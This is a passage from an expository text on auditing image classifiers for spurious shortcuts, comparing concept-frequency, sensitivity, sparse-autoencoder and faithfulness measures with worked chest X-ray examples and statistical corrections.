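|---|---|---|
| Uses only opacity | 100% | about 80% |
| Uses only the marker | about 67% | 100% |
| Base rate | 20% | 24% |

Labels for both opacity and the marker help. Among the 200 X-rays with opacity, the marker is on about 80% of the 100 highest-scoring ones and about 80% of the rest, so it is no longer over-represented. But this comparison requires someone to have thought of labelling opacity, and it fails if opacity and the marker always appear together.

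Units inside real models can be just as ambiguous. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found sparse autoencoder features that were active on nearly the same parts of the same images but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. They told these features apart by strengthening or weakening one at a time and using a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image.

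To measure how much the top images reveal about a feature, they also had GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. On photographs of birds and cars, it was right 61–67% of the time with only the top images, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activations raised this to 68–73%, and adding the decoded pictures as well raised it to 69–75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the low-activation images, which are ordinary images that any auditor can collect.

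A feature can also be most active in one part of an image but depend on another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in a CLIP vision transformer back to the parts of the image that produced their activations. A feature they called "despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand and found such mismatches in about 14% of features in layer 22, the highest rate of any layer, and in very few before layer 9.

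### Active but seldom needed

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a feature with coherent top images may still have little influence on the output. In *VisionLogic* (2025), Geng, Jiang and colleagues compared how often features are active with how often they are needed to produce a model's prediction. They studied the last layer of four ImageNet classifiers, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For each photograph, they sorted the features by their contribution to the predicted class, then added them one at a time until the sum gave the same prediction as the full model. The features added by that point are called "selected".

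Many features were often active but seldom selected. One feature in a vision transformer was active in 78.1% of the photographs assigned to a class, but the procedure selected it in only 10.0%. For a feature in another network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 93.0% and 9.3%. The median photograph had 2 to 15 active features and 1 to 7 selected ones, depending on the model.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A feature counts as active if its activation reaches the lowest level at which the procedure ever selected it for that class, so a single unusual photograph can make the threshold very low. A feature can also affect the score without being selected. Suppose features for ears and a tail contribute 2.0 and 1.9 to the score for "fox", and the ears alone are enough to put "fox" ahead of every other class. The procedure selects only the ears, but switching off the tail would still lower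 the score by 1.9. The study shows that a few features are often sufficient for a prediction, but not that the others have no effect.

To find out what a selected feature responds to, Geng and colleagues blurred regions of the photograph until the feature was no longer active. This deactivated 89.9% of the features they tested in a ResNet-50, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area deactivated 81.4%. Deactivation is therefore weak evidence that a feature depends on the blurred region. The blurring itself may also have affected the activations.

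A unit's importance also depends on which output the auditor measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes always exaggerates the damage somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain why those classes were places with beds.

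Earlier work had found that units with a strong preference for one class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised such preferences during training. The networks performed about as well as before, and some improved. So networks don't need selective units, but a network that has them may still use them. For an auditor, damage to individual classes is more useful evidence than the change in overall accuracy.

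It can help to choose the top images by a unit's estimated contribution to the prediction instead of its activation, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes. A unit for fur might be most active on a close-up of a rug but contribute more to the prediction "dog" when there is a dog in the picture. In a last layer like the one Geng and colleagues studied, each feature has a fixed weight for each class. If that weight is positive, ranking by contribution to the class score gives the same order as ranking by activation, so the method is more useful in earlier layers.

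### A concept in every image

Concept frequency can also miss a concept that the model depends on. Every chest X-ray in a probe set shows ribs, so the base rate and every unit's concept frequency are both 100%. The over-representation is therefore zero, whether or not the model uses ribs. If the model uses them to locate the lungs, erasing them could make the pneumonia score drop sharply.

Over-representation cannot exceed 1 − *b*, where *b* is the concept's base rate. A concept in 95% of images can therefore be over-represented by at most five percentage points, and only if it appears in every top image.

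If erasing the ribs makes the model's score collapse, the reason might simply be that the image is so unusual. The model has probably never processed a chest X-ray without ribs. Erasing something else of similar size that also appears in every chest X-ray, such as the collarbones, would be a useful comparison.

### The four combinations

In this table, "high" frequency means that the concept is clearly over-represented in the images with the highest class scores, and sensitivity is the effect of adding or removing the concept.

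| Frequency | Sensitivity | Example | What an auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Markers are common in the top images, and erasing them lowers the score | The model probably relies on markers, provided the edit changed nothing else |
| High | Low | The model uses only opacity, which usually comes with a marker | The marker probably accompanies something the model uses |
| Low | High | Every X-ray shows ribs, and erasing them lowers the score | The output depends on ribs, unless the edited image is simply too unusual |
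| Low | Low | Markers are no more common in the top images, and erasing them has no effect | There is no evidence of reliance in these images |

High frequency with high sensitivity is the strongest evidence that a model relies on a concept, but one confounder can produce both. If X-rays with markers are also brighter, brightness may explain the markers' high frequency. The edit or concept direction used to measure sensitivity may also include brightness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues often found such accompanying features in the concept directions they tested.

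Even a small side effect of an edit can mislead an auditor. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a person whom a model nearly classifies as old. An edit meant to change something else could also make the person look slightly older and so change the classification, which the auditor would then attribute to the wrong concept.

High frequency with low sensitivity doesn't rule out a problem either. Opacity or a marker alone may be enough for the model's prediction, just as a harbour or a hull alone was enough for the ship classifier. Erasing the marker from an X-ray with both would then change nothing. The auditor should also add markers to some of the 720 X-rays that have neither opacity nor a marker, where the effect would be obvious.

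When frequency and sensitivity are both low, the auditor needs to check whether the probe set could have revealed any reliance on the concept. PH2, for example, has no photographs of rulers, so the auditor would have to add some rulers before concluding anything about them. A concept that lowers the score will also be rare among the top-scoring images, which is a reason to count concepts among the lowest-scoring images too.

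### When the probe set reverses a correlation

Janizek and colleagues tested whether VCR gives the right answer when the probe images have different correlations from the training images. They trained 60 copies of OpenFlamingo-4B, ten for each of six pairs of simple features, such as red and green. In the training images, a reliable feature appeared in every positive example and no negative ones. A misleading feature appeared in 10% of positive examples and 90% of negative ones, so the models should have learned to treat it as evidence for the negative label. In the 200 probe images, the misleading feature appeared in 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones.

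VCR gave the right direction for the misleading feature 92% of the time. The simpler method, correlating CLIP scores with the model's predictions, did so only 18% of the time. Correlations in the probe set made it less accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. For the reliable feature, VCR was right 98% of the time and the correlational method 100%.

The 92% may not be the exact share of correct answers. Janizek and colleagues counted a negative score as correct because of how they had built the training data. Since the reliable feature predicted the label perfectly, some models may have learned to ignore the misleading one.

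In this experiment, the answer from concept frequency could depend on how many top images the auditor counts. If the reliable feature has a larger effect on the model's output than the misleading one, the 20 highest-scoring images are the positive examples without the misleading feature. Its concept frequency is then zero, which the auditor would see as strong evidence that it doesn't raise the score. In the top 100, its frequency is 80%, compared with a base rate of 50%, which the auditor would see as strong evidence that it does.

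The experiment is good evidence that VCR can find the sign of an effect when a model uses a feature. It is weaker evidence that VCR would work in the X-ray example, where the model ignores the marker. If a layer represents opacity but not markers, the best way to predict "marker" from its activations is to use opacity. The concept direction for "marker" would then be mostly a direction for opacity, and VCR would wrongly report that markers raise the pneumonia score.

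### ICON decomposition: testing concepts jointly

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, published in August, address this problem by testing all the listed concepts together. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains:

1. The auditor labels a set of images for every concept on the list, adds the correct diagnosis as one more variable, and records the layer's activations.
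2. A statistical method called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of the concepts and a weighted mix of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts both mixes from the data and looks for another pair, stopping when a new pair adds very little.
3. For each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their weight in the mix. The top-ranked concept gets credit for all the variance it can explain, including any it shares with others. Each concept after it gets credit only for what it adds.
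4. ICON adds up each concept's credit over all pairs and reports the remaining variance as unexplained.

With Imp(*cₖ*) as the share credited to variable *k* and *σ*² as the unexplained share,

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1.$$

In the X-ray example, the correlation between opacity and the marker is 0.656. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which is 1 for X-rays with opacity and 0 for the rest, and ignore the diagnosis for simplicity. Tested alone, the marker explains 0.656², or 43%, of the activation's variance. ICON attributes 100% to opacity and none to the marker, which is correct because the activation depends only on opacity.

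The same rule can greatly understate a real shortcut. If the activation were 0.6 times opacity plus 0.4 times the marker, with both scaled to the same spread, ICON would assign 89% of the credit to opacity and 11% to the marker. With nearly equal weights, the slightly stronger concept would get about 83% and the other about 17%, and a tiny change in the weights could swap the two shares. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide shared variance, and say they chose this rule to reduce false positives.

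ICON seems to reduce the false importance that irrelevant concepts gain from being correlated with relevant ones. In tests on simulated images, raising the correlation between irrelevant concepts and concepts that did affect the picture from 0 to 0.6 increased the importance that ordinary classifiers assigned to the irrelevant concepts by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON was also the most accurate of eight methods in the two hidden layers tested. For the model's final output, a standard regression method was slightly better, so an auditor who can't see inside the model loses little by using that instead.

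Rane and colleagues then pasted a microscope lens artefact into photographs of melanomas. They used nine sets of photographs, in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, to audit a model that had never seen the artefact in training. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers on every set, while ordinary classifiers gave it up to 12%. TCAV scores also stayed high, whether they came from classifier directions or Pattern-CAVs. This suggests that concept directions produce false alarms for concepts a model ignores. However, Rane and colleagues assumed the artefact's true importance was zero, and networks can react to objects they never saw in training. Comparing the model's output with and without the artefact would have been a stronger check.

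ICON also detected the shortcut when models did rely on it. As the share of training melanomas with the artefact rose from zero to 90%, the artefact's importance in the class scores rose from about zero to 43%. In the photographs used for this audit, only 10% of melanomas had the artefact. A stronger correlation between artefact and diagnosis would make detection harder, because ICON could attribute their shared variance to the diagnosis.

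Results from hidden layers are less direct evidence that a model relies on a concept. Part of the early layers represented the artefact in both the clean model and a model trained to use it, but only the second model still represented it in the layers near the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers.

ICON was applied to two models that analyze brain scans. The first distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the largest share of the model's output to sex. Retraining the model on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking reduced accuracy to 53.3%, so most of the improvement over chance had probably depended on sex. The second model estimated people's age. Ordinary classifiers ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, probably because older people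 are more likely to be retired, but ICON gave it almost no importance. A separate statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the model's estimate after accounting for age and seven other concepts.

ICON still assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly and that the list includes the important ones. In the skin-lesion models, at least about 80% of the variance in every hidden layer was unexplained, which could be due to missing concepts, nonlinear ones or both. A missing concept can also inflate the importance of a listed one. If opacity is left off the list, the marker's score returns to 43%, unless the effect is attributed to the diagnosis instead. If every X-ray with opacity had a marker and no others did, the two concepts would have identical labels, so only editing an image could separate them.

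## Tests of the measures where the right answer is known

Frequency and sensitivity measures return a number for any concept an auditor enters, even one the model ignores. To check whether these numbers are meaningful, researchers need models whose reliance on a concept is already known. A valid measure should detect reliance that researchers have planted in a model and report none where there is none. Its results should also predict how the model behaves on new images and stay roughly the same when someone repeats the audit with different example images or another random seed.

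Detection alone is easy, because a measure that flagged every concept would find every planted shortcut. Even at a low false alarm rate, false findings can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a model relies on 10 of 1,000 concepts, and a measure flags 90% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990. That gives 9 correct findings and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged concepts affect the output.

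### Shortcuts that the auditor doesn't suspect

Kim and colleagues knew which concepts to test in their caption experiment, as did Janizek and colleagues in their benchmark of VCR, but a real auditor may not know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, so that the artefact predicted that class.

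They then checked what each model had learned by adding the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's score was the share of these images that it now assigned to the artefact's class, so 180 of 200 X-rays would give a score of 0.9. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class. The "right answer" in this study therefore itself comes from an intervention on images.

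When the researchers tested for the artefacts by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. It gave few false alarms on normal models. To imitate an auditor who suspects nothing, they then compared TCAV scores for ordinary concepts only. A statistical test found no difference between normal models and models with a shortcut. Such a test can easily miss a difference if the list of concepts is short, but the result is plausible because there is no obvious reason why a score for a bone feature would reveal a hospital tag.

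Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
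|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the model with the shortcut. Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV scores seem to have made people a little more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model (the median response was 3).

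Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people notice. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model relied on the artefact, and tested it on explanations of unseen models. The classifier was right 71–74% of the time with concept-based explanations, 72–83% with heat maps and 80–89% with lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

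This is good evidence that the information exists, but an auditor would struggle to use it. The classifier had learned from 140 models, half of which relied on the artefact, and an auditor with such a collection would already suspect the artefact. With concept-based explanations, accuracy also fell from 79–86% on probe images that contained the artefact to 58–65% on images without it.

Later methods try to find the concepts a model relies on without the user having to suspect them first. VCR can test 20,000 words, SPELUNKA takes its concepts from captions, and the agent SAIA proposes its own. SAIA's results on 130 models deliberately made to rely on known concepts are probably the most direct evidence that this approach can work. All three methods might still miss a background blur, because people and captioning models rarely mention one.

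Researchers also disagree about how often TCAV gives false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found few, whereas Rane and colleagues found high TCAV scores for a lens artefact in a model trained on images without it. The artefact was correlated with melanoma in Rane and colleagues' audit images, so their concept directions may have partly represented melanoma. If so, false alarms are more likely when a concept usually accompanies the disease, which is also when an auditor is most likely to suspect a shortcut.

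### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks, and proposes running each analysis on networks with random weights as well as on the trained one.

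Let *T* be the result for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on its activations. The researcher randomises the weights *B* times and repeats the whole analysis each time. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with a result of at least } T}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, three of which do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

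The paper's experiments used language models. In one, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing in every layer, but they never did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only classifiers using the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised controls. In another experiment, classifiers predicted the coordinates of places from their names using the activations of Pythia, another language model. Those using its last layers clearly outperformed those using randomised versions of the same layers.

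Random layers can do well because they pass on much of the information in the input. The same probably applies to rulers in photographs, since random filters also respond to high-contrast lines. A classifier that finds rulers in a trained network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about rulers during training.

An auditor could use the same control for concept frequency by counting rulers among the top images of randomised networks. A random network still ranks images, perhaps by brightness or contrast, so any concept that is correlated with brightness could be over-represented in its top set.

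In an audit, the control is practical only for testing a short list of findings. With *B* networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so meeting VCR's threshold of 0.0000025 for 20,000 words would take 399,999 random networks.

More importantly, a concept can pass the test even if the model ignores it. In the X-ray example, a model that uses only lung opacity has hospital markers on about 80% of its top images. Most random networks would not, so the marker would easily pass. A better comparison would be a model trained on similar images in which markers don't predict the disease, but auditors can rarely train one.

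### Random features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need their own control, because even one with random features may seem to find concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some features were much more common than others.

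All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all the most common ones, so they may miss a rare shortcut that an auditor is looking for. However, real vision models may not pack 32 features into each dimension, and Cammarata's essay gives some reason to think they don't.

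They then trained autoencoders on two language models and compared them with versions in which some parts were kept random or close to random. One version had fixed random feature directions. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had fixed random values for the weights that determine when each feature is active.

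| Test | Fully trained | Best constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a description when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers overstate how well the constrained versions perform. The best version differed between tests, and the one that did best at changing facts could still learn a lot within its constraint. For example, if a feature's true direction is perpendicular to the random starting point, a vector made of 0.8 times the starting point and 0.6 times the true direction meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the true direction. Two unrelated directions in that model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

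The score for changing facts fell to about 0.56 with completely fixed directions, but it was still 0.68 when the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning. Across all layers and models, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on changing facts and 21 of 30 on detecting concepts. So training usually helps, but a high score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

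In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on CLIP, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. A common score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature, was nearly the same for all three. Another, which measures how well an autoencoder preserves each image's neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

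Two measures that Klotz and colleagues designed did detect the difference. The first finds up to three features that together best match the human labels for a concept. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. An image-editing model made the pairs, and people checked them.

Suppose in 100 such pairs, the features matched to "striped" switch on in 40 and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The features matched to "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 30, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first net change minus the second, or 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. The actual score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations.

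The two measures did not always agree. With TopK autoencoders on bird photographs, the match with human labels improved as the number of features grew from 128 to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all autoencoders, the two measures were positively correlated on bird photographs, but the correlation was near zero or negative on photographs of everyday scenes. A feature can therefore match the labels for a concept well and still respond poorly when someone edits that concept in an image. An auditor who picks features by how well they match labels should test them on edited images before relying on them.

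### Explanations that are supposed to reproduce the output

Some methods explain a model's output by finding concepts in its final layer and giving each one an importance for every class. If such an explanation is *faithful*, a person should be able to work out the model's output from it, including on new images. Suppose an explanation of "zebra" gives stripes an importance of 3 and hooves an importance of 1. For a photograph where stripes have a strength of 2 and hooves a strength of 1, the explanation predicts a class score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the model's actual score is 3, the explanation is not faithful.

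A surrogate is the rule for getting from the explanation to an output. Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) showed that complicated surrogates can make poor explanations look faithful. One existing surrogate rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept strengths and feeds them to the model's own final layer. It never uses the importances, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the result. Another trains an extra network with about a million parameters to connect the concepts to the output.

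Their alternative, SURF, uses only the calculation in the zebra example. For concept strengths *sₖ* and importances *αᵢₖ*, the predicted score for class *i* is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,s_k.$$

SURF compares these scores with the model's actual scores. It also converts both into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. The error ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

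To test the surrogates, they used the final layer's own weights as a perfect explanation and then randomised parts of it. The errors in the probabilities were:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the activations | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Trains an extra network | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The extra network did far better with random concepts than with the correct ones, so its score was a poor measure of the explanation. SURF passed, but this was partly guaranteed because its formula has the same form as the final layer. SURF also works only on that layer.

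They then used SURF on seven methods, each with five concepts per class, for a ResNet-50 that recognises objects:

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% |

ICE nearly always gave the right top class while getting most of the probability wrong, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of faithfulness. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. For a model that estimates age from faces, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the model's by 3.7 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's.

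Errors of scale can't fully explain the SURF results, even if SURF penalises importances that are correct relative to one another but on the wrong scale. The order of the classes doesn't depend on a common scale, yet the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores was at most 0.37.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest another cause. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images. This matters less to an auditor with a narrow question, because an explanation that reproduces most class scores badly could still be right about the effect of rulers on the melanoma score.

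### Scores for the names of units

Concept frequency failed the doubled-labels test run by Oikarinen and colleagues, who applied it and the halved-labels test to 18 ways of scoring how well a name fits a unit. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC, which combines misses and false alarms over all possible thresholds. Most of the failures involved rare concepts. In simulations of the doubled-labels test, every measure except concept frequency passed when the concept appeared in more than 10% of images.

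Over-representation was not among the 18, but its behaviour is easy to calculate. If a concept has frequency *f* and base rate *b*, doubling its labels at random lowers the over-representation by

$$\frac{b\,(f-b)}{1-b}.$$

For a concept that appears in every top image but in only 0.1% of all images, this is 0.1 percentage points out of 99.9, so over-representation hardly penalises an overly broad name for a rare concept.

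Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct names they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They paired each neuron with correct and incorrect names and checked whether each measure scored the correct pairs higher. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about zero, correlation averaged 0.88 across vision and language models, IoU 0.81, coverage 0.80 and concept frequency 0.67.

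Correlation fell to 0.66 when calculated on a mixture of top images and random ones instead of a normal sample. It also failed the doubled-labels test, because it depends mostly on the top images in such a mixture. Chiaburu and colleagues used this kind of mixture to score the features of vision autoencoders, so their scores may be too high for overly broad descriptions.

These results are a good reason not to name a unit by concept frequency alone. They matter less when an auditor uses concept frequency to search for shortcuts, because the auditor wants to know whether rulers are suspiciously common and doesn't need "ruler" to be the best name for the unit.

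### Repeating the audit

Some of the evidence on repeatability is discouraging. Ramaswamy and colleagues got different names for the same neurons when they used two different probe sets, and Nicolson and colleagues found TCAV scores that conflicted between layers. Sparse autoencoders can also vary between training runs because they start from random weights. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests for this by training a second autoencoder for each vision model, with a different random seed, and separately scoring the features that appear in both autoencoders.

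A result that changes with the seed or the probe set is weak evidence about the model, but a stable result can still be wrong. In the X-ray example, repeating the audit with X-rays from a hospital that puts markers on all or none of its films would be more informative than adding another thousand X-rays from the original hospital.

### Screening needs less than proof

Defenders of these measures can reply that many of the tests are too strict, because an auditor who uses a measure to decide what to investigate doesn't need it to be right every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses. Janizek and colleagues also treat VCR's hits as hypotheses.

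The example of 1,000 concepts shows why this is a strong defence. The measure flagged 9 concepts that mattered and about 50 that did not. Testing these 59 on edited images is far less work than testing all 1,000. If the second test also detects 90% of real effects and wrongly flags 5% of the concepts that do not matter, about 8 correct findings and 2 or 3 false ones remain, so roughly three-quarters of the final list is right. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, which may not hold if both use the same CLIP-type model to identify the concept.

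But a second test can't recover a shortcut that the first one missed, so misses are more serious in screening than false alarms, which are tolerable. Adebayo and colleagues found the most misses for artefacts that were hard to see or that nobody had thought to test. Whoever controls the model or the probe data can also distort these measures. Finding no shortcuts is therefore much weaker evidence than confirming one, and an auditor who finds none should also report how many planted shortcuts of a similar kind the same procedure detected.

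## Audits at scale: how they are built and what they have found

A vision model can have thousands of units, and a list of possible shortcuts can run to thousands of words. Nobody can check every combination by hand, so a large audit uses cheap measures to decide where to spend effort on expensive ones. It can follow five steps:

1. The auditor writes down which concepts would be valid reasons for each output and which would not. This comes first because it is easy to justify almost any concept once it has turned up in the results.
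2. A frequency count picks out concepts that are over-represented in the highly activating images.
3. A sensitivity measure ranks concepts by how much the output seems to depend on them.
4. The auditor adds the top few concepts to images, or removes them, and records how the output changes.
5. The auditor reports the size of each effect, the probe set, the labeller and every concept tested, including those that came to nothing.

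An auditor who follows this order too strictly can miss a shortcut. Ribs appear in every chest X-ray, so a frequency screen would discard them before anyone measured the model's sensitivity to them. VCR takes only seconds longer for 20,000 words than for 500, so an auditor who can run it has little reason to test only the concepts that passed the screen.

### Testing 20,000 words at once

Suppose an auditor tests 20,000 words on a model that uses none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 words will appear significant by chance. The *Bonferroni correction*, which VCR uses, lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. The probability of any false alarms in the audit is then at most 5%.

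With a threshold this strict, some real effects fail too. To pass, a measured effect has to be at least about 4.7 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2 for a single test. If the true effect is 4 standard errors from zero, the measured effect will pass only about a quarter of the time.

*False discovery control* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the concepts that pass, instead of trying to prevent every one. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *i* for which

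$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

where *q* is the share of false alarms the auditor will tolerate. Everything up to that rank passes. With 20,000 words and *q* = 5%, the threshold is 0.0000025 for the first word, 0.00025 for the 100th and 0.0005 for the 200th. If the 200th p-value is 0.0004 and no later one meets its threshold, 200 words pass, and the auditor should expect about 10 of them at most to be false alarms.

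That is usually a good tradeoff for screening, since image edits can remove the false alarms later. But the 5% limit applies to the list as a whole. Suppose 190 of the 200 words are different names for a ruler and its markings, and the model does respond to rulers. The other 10 words could all be false alarms without exceeding the limit, in which case every finding except the ruler would be wrong. Grouping words with similar meanings before the test reduces this problem.

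An auditor who screens 20,000 words by frequency and then tests the best 200 for sensitivity can safely divide the significance threshold by 200 instead of 20,000 if the second test uses new images. If it uses the same images, a chance pattern that got a word through the screen may also help it pass the test.

Neither correction helps when a concept's direction represents a different concept. If the direction for "marker" mostly represents lung opacity, its slope is truly nonzero, so a stricter significance threshold will not remove the result.

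A correction also cannot recover a concept that is missing from the list. At best, a related word appears in its place and the auditor notices the mismatch by looking closely at the images. SPELUNKA and SAIA avoid a fixed list. ICON uses one but reports how much of a layer's variation the list leaves unexplained.

### What each step requires

How far an audit can go depends on what the model's owner will share:

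| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Count concepts in the images with the highest class scores | A probe set and the model's scores |
| Count concepts in a neuron's top images | The layer's activations |
| Measure sensitivity along a concept direction | Activations and gradients |
| Edit images | The model's outputs and a way to make the edits |
| Switch off units or erase concepts | The ability to change activations during a run |
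| Retrain the model without a shortcut | The weights and suitable training images |

An outsider with access only to outputs can therefore do the first and last steps of the procedure, the initial count and the image edits. The steps in between mainly help to choose which edits to make. Without them, an outsider can still make the right edits but has to rely more on guesses and on correlations in the probe set.

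Another option is to study an open model that behaves similarly. Janizek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got better at classifying skin lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin when the prompt included solved examples. They couldn't obtain GPT-4o's gradients, but they found the same pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and examined that model instead. The two models may show the pattern for different reasons, so studying OpenFlamingo can suggest what to test on GPT-4o but can't establish what GPT-4o relies on.

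### SemanticLens: comparing neurons with expectations

SemanticLens, the method that Dreyer and colleagues used for their melanoma audit, describes every neuron in a layer without human labels. For each neuron *k*, it collects a set *Eₖ* of highly activating images, usually 30, and crops away the parts that contributed almost nothing to the activation. A CLIP-type model *F* turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron:

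$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x).$$

The cosine similarity *s* between this average and the vector for a phrase is roughly a soft version of concept frequency. The neuron's similarity to "palm tree" will be high if nearly all the crops show palm trees, and lower if only a few do.

The auditor supplies two lists of phrases, one of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. A neuron's valid alignment is its best match on the valid list, minus its similarity to an empty phrase:

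$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{v\,\in\,\text{valid}}\big[s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(\varnothing,\vartheta_k)\big].$$

Spurious alignment uses the other list in the same way. Suppose a neuron's best match is "ruler" on the spurious list, at 0.27, and "ragged border" on the valid list, at 0.18, and its similarity to the empty phrase is 0.20. Its spurious alignment is 0.07 and its valid alignment is −0.02, so the neuron counts as one for a spurious concept. If both alignments were negative, the auditor would inspect the neuron by hand.

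Subtracting the similarity to an empty phrase does not correct for how common a concept is in the dataset. Every photograph in a skin-lesion collection shows skin, so the phrase "skin" might match nearly every neuron, whatever the neurons respond to. Taking the best match also favours a longer list of phrases, because it has more chances to produce a high score.

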